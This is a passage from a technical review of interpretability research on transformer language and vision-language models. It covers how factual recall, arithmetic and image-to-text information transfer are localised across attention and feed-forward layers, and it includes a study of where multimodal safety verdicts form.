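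They also tested whether the model could recall facts without the entity's name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity vector, and activated the entity's neuron. The right answer was then among the model's top five words for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% is probably optimistic, because they chose the best activation strength separately for each entity.

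These neurons seem to identify the entity so that other parts of the model can retrieve facts about it. The Obama neuron responded to most misspellings of the name, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in several languages. But some of them may respond to a word more than to an entity. The list has the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy.

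The athlete study found no such sharing of neurons across facts about Michael Jordan, although it tested only blocks 2 to 6. The difference may also come from the models. Yona and colleagues found candidate neurons in the early blocks of all seven models they tested, but changing them had much less consistent effects outside the Qwen family.

### How recall changes during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall across 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B and the finished model. They traced which attention heads and feed-forward layers contributed to each prediction and classified them by how specialised they were. Some contributed to text in general, some to names and answers, some to answers for one relation, and some only to the answer for a single fact.

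The number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, and many heads changed roles. Those that contributed only to particular answers changed most. At the last of the 40 checkpoints, this group's overlap with the same group in the finished model was just 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical groups. But that checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens of training, and the finished model was trained on about 2.7 trillion, so the heads had most of training left in which to change.

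Feed-forward layers looked steadier than attention heads. All 32 contributed throughout training, and most kept a general role, though many became specific to certain relations at around the time the model's accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that these layers may form a stable base that gradually refines what attention provides. They also point out that their method makes this result more likely, because it treats a whole feed-forward layer, with thousands of neurons, as one unit and uses a stricter threshold for feed-forward layers than for heads. Individual neurons could have changed roles often without affecting how the layer was classified.

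### Does recall use different parts of the model from reasoning?

If early feed-forward layers specialise in looking up facts, damaging them should affect recall more than reasoning. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) reported that disabling the layers, heads and neurons they associated with recall in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reduced recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the parts they associated with reasoning reduced reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%.

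The test used only 30 prompts of each kind, so a drop of 15% is four or five answers. Some of the reasoning prompts contained their own answers. For example, one included the facts that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, followed by a question about which continent Paris is in. The experiment may therefore partly separate recall from copying, as the colour task did.

Fartale and colleagues concluded that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning. But the layers they found to be consistently specialised don't fit that description well. The reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the recall layers ranged from 3 to 25.

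## In arithmetic, do feed-forward layers compute what attention has gathered?

A language model can start looking up facts about an athlete as soon as it has processed the name, but to complete "226 − 68 =" it has to combine two numbers. It could do this at "68", where attention can already reach "226", or at the last token. Most of the evidence suggests it happens at the last token, so arithmetic fits the common account better than factual recall does.

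### Numbers go in and a result comes out

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave GPT-J pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers and copied the output of one layer at a time from one run into the other. At the last token, the largest effects came from attention in blocks 11 to 18 and from feed-forward layers around block 20.

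A layer could have such an effect because its output carries the numbers or because it carries the result. To find out which, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a layer's output from one question to the other should change nothing if that output contains only the result. The last-token feed-forward layers in the upper half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all feed-forward layers when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when they matched. The attention layers with the largest effects were much the same in both tests. Attention therefore seems to deliver the numbers, while the later feed-forward layers output the result.

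A feed-forward layer that only amplified a finished result would also pass this test. But if attention had delivered that result, attention's effect should have shrunk along with the feed-forward layers' effect when the answers matched.

These late layers also mattered much less on other tasks. Their share was 4.2% when GPT-J had to recall a fact and 8.7% when it only had to find a number in the prompt, so the layers do more than prepare the model to output a number. Pythia-2.8B was initially poor at problems with three numbers, and its late layers had a share of 13.5%. After extra training raised its accuracy to about 40%, the share was 24.7%.

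In GPT-J, unlike in the usual transformer block, the attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel on the same input, so a feed-forward layer can use only what attention gathered in earlier blocks.

### Wait, transfer, compute

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little communication between tokens a model needs for mental arithmetic. They made Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, solve problems such as A + B + C under three restrictions:

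1. For the first 15 blocks, no token receives information about the particular numbers at other tokens.
2. In the next two blocks, the last token can read all the others, but they can't read one another.
3. In the remaining 15 blocks, the last token works alone.

The first restriction uses a technique they call context-aware mean ablation. It replaces the vector at each position t with an average over other prompts that have the same token there:

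h̃ₜ = average of hₜ over prompts x′ with x′ₜ = xₜ

For "42 + 20 + 15 =", the vector at "42" becomes the average vector at that position across many sums that start with 42. It can still represent the number 42 and its place in a three-number sum, but it contains nothing about 20 or 15. Cruder substitutes, such as each token's original input vector or a run of the model on that token alone, reduced the restricted model's performance to zero. The early blocks evidently do general preparation that the model needs, even though they don't need to move information about the numbers between positions.

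The other restrictions use attention-based peeking, a form of attention knockout in which every token can still attend to itself and to the marker that opens the text. Blocking attention to that marker severely damaged the model.

The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of problems the full model solves that the restricted model also solves:

| Problem | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
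| A + B + C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A − B + C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A + B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A − B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

On A + B + C, Llama-3-8B lost almost no accuracy under the restrictions, but its performance collapsed when the waiting period was extended by one block or the transfer was shortened to a single block. The low score on A − B + C may be weak evidence about the restrictions' effect, because the full Llama-3-8B solved only 29.6% of those problems. Multiplication is a more serious exception. Llama-3.1-8B failed on about half of the products it could otherwise calculate, so it must normally use some communication between tokens that the restrictions removed.

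Faithfulness for addition also depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.000 for "The sum of A and B is", but 0.005 for a short story about cookies and 0.001 for a line of Python code, although the full model solved nearly all of these problems. In a story, the tokens probably have to exchange information earlier, before the model can tell which calculation to do.

High faithfulness shows only that this amount of communication is enough. To test whether the unrestricted model works in the same way, Mamidanna and colleagues disabled the last token's attention to other tokens in one block of the full model at a time. Disabling it in block 15 (counting from 0), the first transfer block, caused a large drop on every task. They also removed attention heads from the two transfer blocks of the restricted model. With only five of the 64 heads left, it still answered 95.5% of the A + B + C problems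 correctly, and three of those five attended to the first, second and third numbers respectively. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found a similar boundary near block 16, after which three-digit addition takes place almost entirely at the last token and depends little on attention.

In the restricted model, the vector at the token for B never contains any information about A, yet the model still gets the sum right. It therefore doesn't need to add A and B at that token before adding C.

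The final stage also uses attention, however. An attention head that can attend only to the last token and the opening marker can still transform the last token's vector, and the weights it gives these two positions can depend on the vector's contents. Two heads, in blocks 26 and 28, consistently had the right answer among the top words in their output. The experiment therefore shows where the model computes the answer, but not how much its feed-forward layers contribute.

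Older models fit the pattern less well. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed seven or eight transfer blocks, and faithfulness for A + B was only about 0.62 to 0.65. All four models represent each number in these problems as one token. Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits, so they may have to arrange the computation differently.

### Decoding after each layer

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used the logit lens to decode the residual stream at the last token after every attention layer and every feed-forward layer, looking for the numbers in the prompt and the result.

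The first number was the top word after at least one attention layer in 49% of queries, and the second number was in 45%. Neither number appeared among the top words after any feed-forward layer. The result appeared much later than the two numbers. With larger numbers, it began to rise around blocks 35 to 40 and became the most likely word only after the last of the 44 blocks. With sums below 100, it appeared as early as block 26 and became the most likely word around blocks 32 to 34.

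In 64% of cases, only one of the two numbers ever reached the top. The researchers suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function, while it represents the other less explicitly and gradually transforms it into the result. The lens is weak evidence for this, because it may have missed the other number.

Their interventions are stronger evidence about attention. They swapped the output of one attention layer between two prompts that differed in a single number or in the operator. The effects were concentrated in blocks 12 to 19, and replacing the operator information in block 14 alone reduced the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. Yet the lens reliably showed the plus sign only after attention in block 37. If the intervention result is right, the model had information about the operator long before the lens could detect it.

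The researchers say that more experiments are needed to confirm whether feed-forward layers rely on what attention brings in. They also compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL, which solved 8% of the small sums and none of the large ones. In GPT-2 XL, the numbers appeared after both kinds of layer, and the predictions after each kind looked very similar. The researchers think that a clear division of labour between the two kinds of layer may be crucial for arithmetic, but the models also differ in size and training. Both models are also old, with GPT-2 XL dating from 2019 and GPT-NeoX-20B from 2022.

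### Adding numbers by turning dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer a possible explanation of how a feed-forward layer could add. They argue that models represent numbers partly as positions on several dials and add them by adding angles. On a dial with ten positions, each step is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The sum is 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. The dial therefore gives the last digit of 12 without a separate step for carrying.

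They found dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions in GPT-J, along with a direction in which the vector changes steadily as the number grows:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10, 100

The researchers call this representation a helix because it combines circles with a straight line. The circles may help because the line alone isn't precise enough. When the researchers added numbers using only a line fitted to GPT-J's vectors, they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

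To add two angles, the model could use the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Attention can bring the cosines and sines of both numbers together, but multiplying them takes a non-linear step, which a feed-forward layer can supply.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in blocks 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. The outputs of feed-forward layers in blocks 14 to 18 then look increasingly like the helix for the sum. These outputs affect the answer mainly through later layers, much like the block 20 layer in Llama-3-8B, which mattered even though the lens showed no answer in it. Feed-forward layers from block 19 onwards read the sum and directly raise the score of the right word.

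The neurons' inputs change in the same way, depending mainly on the two separate numbers up to block 18 and mainly on the sum afterwards. This also agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' results for GPT-J. When the answers matched, the feed-forward layers with the largest effects were in blocks 14 to 18, where the model would still be working with the original numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also classified the 20 most important attention heads. Eleven moved the numbers being added, five passed on the finished sum, and four did some of both and may have helped to create the sum. They could not isolate the calculation that turns the two helices into one, so the model's use of the trigonometric identity remains a hypothesis. Their account also fitted Llama-3.1-8B less well, which they suspected was because of its gated feed-forward layers.

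GPT-J makes the mistakes one would expect from the dials. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, an error that leaves the dials with 2, 5 and 10 positions unchanged.

### One feed-forward layer before and after

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to one feed-forward layer, in block 18. They used ordinary sums and questions such as "What month is six months after August?", and searched for small parts of the last token's vector that represent each input and the answer. If a part represents the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

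For questions about months, weekdays and hours, copying an input in this way worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward layer in block 18. Just after it, accuracy for the month fell by about 80 points, while copying the answer worked almost every time. This is much better evidence that the layer creates the answer than a high recovery rate, because it compares what the model can use before and after the layer. Ordinary addition showed a similar change, but copying a number worked only about 60% of the time before the layer, so the model may already have partly combined the two numbers.

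The layer seems to add plain numbers rather than work with months. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer part of the vector from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model often answered "14".

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, did most of this computation. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron's response had a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron contributed to a dial with the same period. A single neuron's contribution usually didn't point to the answer, but the contributions from neurons with the same period added up to roughly the right angle.

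Gating seems to help by multiplying two projections, which combines the inputs they respond to. For the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one projection that responded to the starting point and another that responded to the offset, or how far to count. In one neuron, the first projection responded to hours divisible by five, and the second responded to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. In ordinary addition, both projections of all 28 neurons responded to both numbers, which makes the mechanism harder to separate into parts.

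The researchers had to amplify the signals on the dials tenfold to steer the model towards a different sum, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They didn't study how the model turns 14 into February.

### Many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that Llama-3-8B uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to "226 − 68 =" because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

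Suppose three other neurons favour even results, results that leave 3 after division by 5, and results between 140 and 165. Among the numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 are even and leave 3 after division by 5, and of these only 158 is below 165. It therefore gets the highest total score, although none of the neurons has calculated 226 − 68. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the main types of rule as numerical ranges, remainders, digit patterns, identical inputs, and small sets of possible results in division.

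Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late feed-forward layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They assigned 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Removing the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally reduced accuracy less on other problems. The drop may be only partial because several rules support each answer, but neurons may also contribute in ways that the rules don't describe.

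Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might fail where too few rules applied. In the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The number of matching rules therefore doesn't predict success, and the strength of each neuron's contribution matters.

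### Separate digits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, proposed that different groups of feed-forward neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes, say, 7 + 1 from other sums in the units position, then replaced one group's activations with those from another problem. If the original problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the other is 261 + 512 = 773, replacing the units group's activations should change the answer to 573.

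The table shows how often the model switched to the predicted answer when it was adding:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |

These figures use the best of several cut-offs for deciding which neurons belong to each group. Even when the model didn't switch, the predicted answer generally gained much more probability than answers with other digits changed. Llama-3 and OLMo-2 represent a three-digit number as a single token, so tokenization doesn't explain why they separate the digits.

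In Llama-3-8B, though, the groups included an average of about 60% of the neurons in each layer. The selection method picks out neurons whose activity varies with a digit, whether or not they affect the answer, so many may contribute little to it. The main tests also left out sums that require carrying, which makes adding digit by digit difficult. In a follow-up, the researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The model tended towards 572 instead of 582, changing the last digit without adding the carried 1, so some other part of the model probably handles carrying.

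### Are these the same mechanism?

The three accounts often describe the same kinds of neuron. A neuron for even results fits the collection of rules and is also part of a dial with two positions. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine its last digit, so neurons for those remainders could belong to a units group. Baeumel and colleagues found some direct support for this in Llama-3-8B, where one neuron for even results belonged to the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They examined only a small selection of neurons by eye, but their suggestion that many rules are fragments of digit-by-digit addition is reasonable.

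Arora and colleagues also looked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for features that earlier research had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as the last digit and the tens digit of the answer. They found neurons for the same types of feature and showed that these neurons contribute to the model's output.

The two accounts disagree about how the neurons combine. In the collection of rules, each neuron independently supports a set of possible answers, whereas on a dial, several neurons contribute parts of an angle that none of them represents alone. The results from block 18 of Llama-3.1-8B favour the dial, at least for the 28 neurons there, but Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons across 16 layers. Neurons in later layers could follow simple rules for turning an angle into a word.

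Sums that require a carry distinguish the accounts more clearly. For 47 + 38, adding on a dial with 100 positions gives 85 directly. Separate groups for the units and tens would give 5 and 7, and something else would have to turn the 7 into an 8. Changing only the 100-position dial would test whether the model relies on it to carry correctly.

Different models may also do arithmetic differently. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models can learn similar representations of numbers without learning to use them in the same way. The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B therefore aren't enough to show what GPT-J's feed-forward layers do, even though both models represent numbers with many of the same periods.

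There is less evidence for operations other than addition and subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. In GPT-J, the helix explained much less of the effect of a number's vector when the task was multiplying by 1.5 than when it was addition. Multiplication was also the operation on which Llama-3.1-8B lost half of its correct answers when the result had to be computed at the last token alone. A feed-forward layer that adds two numbers delivered by attention may therefore not be a good model for how Llama-3.1-8B multiplies them.

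## When does image information reach the text tokens?

Attention has to bring image information to the text tokens before a feed-forward layer can combine it with the question. For questions with one-word answers, most of this transfer seems to finish by about the middle of the network, although the route varies with the question.

### From the image to the question to the last token

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used attention knockout to trace how image information moves through four LLaVA models. They asked six types of question about photographs, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and kept only the questions that the models answered correctly. They then disabled one attention route at a time across a window of nine adjacent transformer blocks and measured how much the probability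 of the correct answer fell.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 blocks, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image had the largest effect in roughly the first five blocks, where it cut the probability by about 60% on average. The effect then faded but returned around block 10, where the probability dropped by about 21% for four of the question types and by less for the other two. Stopping the last token from attending to the question mattered most in the middle blocks, where it cut the probability by up to 30%. Stopping the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on questions about where an object is.

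Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches covering the objects in the question from the rest. The other patches mattered more in the earliest blocks, but the object patches mattered more around block 10. The researchers concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then the details the question asks about. For questions such as "wood or metal?", they found that the later transfer went mainly to the correct option. Attention may therefore already be matching words to image content at this stage, before any late feed-forward layer is involved.

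They also applied the logit lens to the last token. The probability of the lower-case answer, such as "wood", rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model, while the question's information was still reaching that token. In later blocks "Wood" replaced "wood", so some of the late processing only capitalises the answer. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the capitalised form appeared without the lower-case form first.

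### Does the early transfer carry anything?

Attention weights sum to one, so blocking a token's attention to hundreds of visual tokens shifts that weight onto other tokens. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, argue that this shift, rather than lost information, explains most of the damage in early blocks. Instead of blocking the image, they moved all the weight that text tokens gave it onto one randomly chosen visual token. This kept the total weight on the image the same but prevented the text tokens from reading the other 575 visual tokens.

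LLaVA-1.5-7B normally gets 61.95% of the questions in the GQA benchmark right. Its accuracy under each intervention was:

| Blocks changed | Image blocked | Weight moved to one visual token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| Middle blocks | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In early blocks, the model evidently needs some visual token to attend to, but which one hardly matters. The content of the visual tokens becomes important in the middle blocks. Hiding the 10% that received the most attention in blocks 9–15 reduced accuracy to 54.09%, while hiding the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%.

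This is strong evidence against detailed transfer in the first few blocks, but weaker evidence against the transfer of a general impression, which Zhang and colleagues proposed. The image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so a single visual token may contain some of that impression. The two teams also used different measures, and a model can assign much less probability to its answer without changing it. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the early drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the larger 13B version.

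Models also differ in when image information starts to reach the text tokens. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) found that LLaVA processes the image and passes it to the text tokens in the same blocks. In OneVision, a related model, removing the visual tokens from blocks 6–12 badly hurt performance, but blocking the flow of information from image to text there had no such effect, so those blocks seem to work on the image alone.

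### Two routes to the last token

A model may switch to another route when one is blocked. To find the route it normally takes, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of images that give the same question different answers. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image and, in every block, replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from its run on the other image. The visual tokens then favoured the first image's answer, while the question's tokens favoured the second's.

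When asked how two objects in a photograph were placed relative to each other, the model followed the question's tokens 91.4% of the time. When asked to name an object, it followed the visual tokens 96.7% of the time. The last token thus seems to get an object's identity directly from the image, but spatial relations from text tokens that have already received them.

When asked where a single object was, the model used the direct route for simple drawn shapes and mostly the text route for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made the model rely more on the text route when naming objects. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two possible answers, which may partly explain why they saw so little direct transfer.

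Yet when Salazar and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the image in every block, accuracy barely changed on any task, including naming objects. The question's tokens held enough image information for the model to answer without this direct route, so a knockout study alone would not have revealed it.

On the direct route, late feed-forward layers at the last token may combine the image and question information, whereas on the text route the last token may receive the two already combined.

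### Stages at the last token

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, used linear probes to look for stages of processing. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B pictures of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and trained a probe for each of the 32 blocks to identify the dog's breed from the last token's vector. They then changed the question and tested the same probes. If accuracy drops at some block, the new question has altered the vector there in a way that affects the probe's predictions.

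In blocks 1–4, changing the wording made little difference to accuracy, and Yu and Lee call this stage visual grounding. From block 5, even small changes to the wording reduced accuracy, and replacing "show" with "feature" lowered it by about 40% at block 13. They take this as a sign that the model is combining the image with the wording.

To separate reasoning from answering, Yu and Lee asked for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no". The probes performed increasingly well under this change from block 12 to block 15, then worse again. They conclude that blocks 12–15 work out the answer, which is the same in both formats, and that later blocks prepare the particular word. Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 blocks, went through the same stages in the same order, but grounding took only the first block and reasoning lasted from about block 10 to block 20.

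The measurements don't fully support the names of these stages. The probes track information that the model doesn't need for its answer, since a dog's breed has no bearing on whether the picture shows an animal. Yu and Lee also didn't intervene on the model to check what each stage does. The timing is more useful. Answer format starts to dominate about halfway through LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers, and the logit lens showed the answer emerging at a similar relative depth in the 13B model.

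### How much arrives in each block

*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) describes a "transfer ledger", which divides the image's whole effect on an answer among the blocks. The method uses two images, A and B, for which the same yes-or-no question has opposite answers:

1. Run the model on each image and record how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No". The difference between the two scores is the total effect of the image.
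2. Run the model on A up to the end of block k. Replace the visual tokens' vectors with those from B at the same depth, and keep the text tokens' vectors from A.
3. Let the remaining blocks run. Any remaining preference for A's answer must come from information that the text tokens had received by block k.
4. Repeat this after every block. The increase from one block to the next is that block's contribution.

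Suppose the score is 4 for image A and −2 for image B, a total effect of 6. With made-up results at a few depths, the ledger would look like this:

| When the visual tokens are swapped | Score | Effect already in the text tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | −2 | 0 | – |
| After block 7 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| After block 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After the last block | 4 | 6 | 1 |

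The increases always sum to the total. A swap before the first block removes everything specific to A, and a swap after the last block comes too late to affect the answer. The effects of patching separate layers have no such guarantee. In practice, the researchers also run the procedure with A and B exchanged and average the two results. If Cₖ is the average effect already in the text tokens after block k, that block's share is

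rₖ = (Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁) / total effect

where the numerator and the total are averages over many image pairs.

The transfer turned out to be highly concentrated. Counting blocks from 0, the largest contributors were:

| Model | Number of blocks | Largest contributors | Their combined share | Transfer complete before block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 7 and 11 | 83% | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 11 and 15 | 71% | 16 |
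| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8, 10 and 11 | 72% | 14 |

The researchers count the transfer as complete when the part of the effect that still depends on the visual tokens stays within 5% of zero. They checked the ranking with a different intervention, in which the text tokens could read A's visual tokens in only one block and B's in all the others. This intervention produced the same three largest contributors, in the same order, in both Qwen3.5 models.

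Some of the concentration in Qwen3.5 probably comes from its design. Only every fourth block has full attention, including blocks 7, 11 and 15. All of LLaVA's blocks have full attention, and its transfer is more spread out, with 98.8% of it in blocks 6–14. That leaves almost nothing for the first six blocks, which supports Fan and colleagues. But the ledger measures only differences between two images that change the answer, so a general impression the two images share would cancel out.

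The method attributes effects to whole blocks because the swaps take place between them. Attention brings in the image information, but how that information affects the answer also depends on what the feed-forward layer then does with it. If attention in block 11 brings the dog's features to the word "dog" and the feed-forward layer in that block combines the two, the method attributes both steps to block 11.

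A late feed-forward layer may get no credit even if the answer depends on it. Suppose attention in block 25 reads nothing from the image, and the feed-forward layer there turns evidence already in the text tokens into "Yes". That layer receives the same input whether the researchers swap the visual tokens just before block 25 or just after it, so the two scores are equal and block 25 has a share of zero.

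### Dropping the visual tokens or freezing them

If the text tokens already contain the necessary image information, the model should be able to continue without the visual tokens, and for short answers it mostly can. Dropping them at the depth predicted from the ledger lowered scores by at most 1.6 points on three benchmarks, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and two Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the last 20 blocks of LLaVA-v1.6-13B. This cut running time by about 40% without losing accuracy. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 12B needs the information in its image tokens only up to about block 23.

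The depth at which visual tokens can be safely dropped depends on the questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it is block 14 for yes-or-no questions, according to the ledger, but when Fan and colleagues dropped the tokens from block 20 onwards, the model's GQA score fell by 2.8 points. Dropping them from block 26 onwards barely lowered the score.

Longer answers, however, can depend on the visual tokens in later blocks. When Qwen3.5-4B had to write out its reasoning on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, dropping the visual tokens at block 16 reduced accuracy by 18.0 points in mathematics and 13.6 in logical reasoning. Yet by that depth, only 1.3% of the image's effect on the mathematics answers, measured at the end of the prompt, still depended on the visual tokens.

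The model loses accuracy because the tokens it generates go back to the image. To show this, the researchers separated two things that dropping does at once: it stops later blocks from updating the visual tokens, and it stops other tokens from reading them. The table gives accuracy on 100 mathematics questions, with each change starting at the depth where the ledger says the transfer is complete:

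| Condition | Visual tokens updated | Generated tokens can read them | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Yes | 76% | 72% |
| Dropped | No | No | 57% | 50% |
| Reading blocked | Yes | No | 57% | 55% |
| Frozen | No | Yes | 75% | 69% |

Freezing the visual tokens avoids most of the loss. Their vectors stay as they are at that depth, but text tokens can still read them. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to use a table of fares to work out how much more it costs to take a car on one ferry than on another. With frozen visual tokens, it found the fares of $7 and $5 and subtracted them correctly. Without the visual tokens, its answer began with the same 31 tokens but then gave the fares as $4 and $3.

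The researchers also asked Qwen3-VL-4B for four details from images, such as a number in a table, after it had processed the original prompt. It got all four wrong when it could use only the prompt's text tokens, and all four right when it could read the visual tokens. Four cases is a small sample, and the text tokens might contain such details in a form that a follow-up question can't retrieve. Still, the result fits the ferry example. The text tokens receive enough information for the first word of an answer, but perhaps not every number that a later step needs.

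Fan and colleagues' results from LLaVA-1.5-7B agree. Hiding the image from generated tokens in every block lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, from 31.2 to 26.1, but lowered its GQA accuracy only from 62.0% to 61.7%.

*Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) gives separate support for freezing visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the visual tokens' vectors change sharply after block 24, but freezing them after that block did little harm. A late layer can therefore change a visual token greatly with almost no effect on the answer.

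Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found that generated tokens don't depend on visual tokens throughout a long answer, and that this dependence is concentrated in intermediate layers and very weak in the final ones. This could be consistent with the ferry example if the model gets the numbers from the image early in its reasoning, in layers soon after the middle of the network.

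### How evidence reaches a safety judgement

The text route also appears when a model judges whether a request is safe. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region. For example, "Can I cross now?" might come with a picture of a green or red traffic light. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer "Yes" if the combination of request and image was safe and "No" if it wasn't.

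They copied vectors from the safe run into the unsafe run for the pairs that each model judged correctly. In early layers, copying the visual tokens of the changed region partly restored the safe verdict. In middle layers, copying the text tokens after the image worked better, with average recovery rates that peaked between 0.59 and 0.94. Copying the last token had almost no effect until 54–70% of the way through the layers, depending on the model, and then restored the verdict almost fully.

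Blocking the last token from attending to any of the visual tokens left at least 92% of the gap between the safe and unsafe scores. Blocking the text after the image from attending to them left only 24–56%. Like the patching results, this suggests that image information first reaches the text after the image and then passes from that text to the last token.

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, it could still answer a direct question about the dangerous detail, such as whether the light was red. The visual tokens held the evidence as clearly as in the cases the model got right. But under the safety question, the representations of the text tokens after the image moved only 9–20% as far in the "unsafe" direction, compared with 75–85% under the direct question. Strengthening these text tokens' attention to selected visual tokens corrected 32 of 59 such failures.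 In those 32 cases, the later layers could evidently reach the right verdict but had received too little evidence.

The verdict first reaches the last token as a distinction between safe and unsafe, before it becomes a choice between words. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found a direction in the token's vector that separates safe from unsafe, almost at right angles to the one that separates "Yes" from "No". Removing the safe–unsafe direction over five layers eliminated at least 72% of the gap between the verdicts, while removing the "Yes"–"No" direction had little effect. When the researchers reversed the instruction so that "Yes" meant unsafe, the direction turned towards the answer word only a few layers later.

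For short answers, late layers therefore mostly transform image evidence that attention has already moved to the text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 18 of the 32 blocks remain after this transfer, though attention in these blocks may still have to move the evidence from the question's words to the last token. Object naming in Qwen3-VL-4B is an exception, because the last token attends directly to the visual tokens, in later layers.

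## Do late feed-forward layers build up combined image and text content?

Once the text tokens have received the relevant image information, later feed-forward layers could combine it with the question. From a patching experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, Li and colleagues concluded that these layers do this at the last token. Their results show that the layers' outputs can help restore a lost answer, but not that the layers themselves combined the image information with the question.

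### Restoring one component in one block

Li and colleagues showed the models 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of labelled images, and asked them to answer "Yes" or "No", in one word, whether a photograph contained a given object. The correct answer was always "Yes". Adding Gaussian noise to the whole photograph lowered the probability of that answer. The researchers then restored one component (the output of an attention layer, the output of a feed-forward layer, or the residual stream) to its value from the clean run and calculated the recovery rate.

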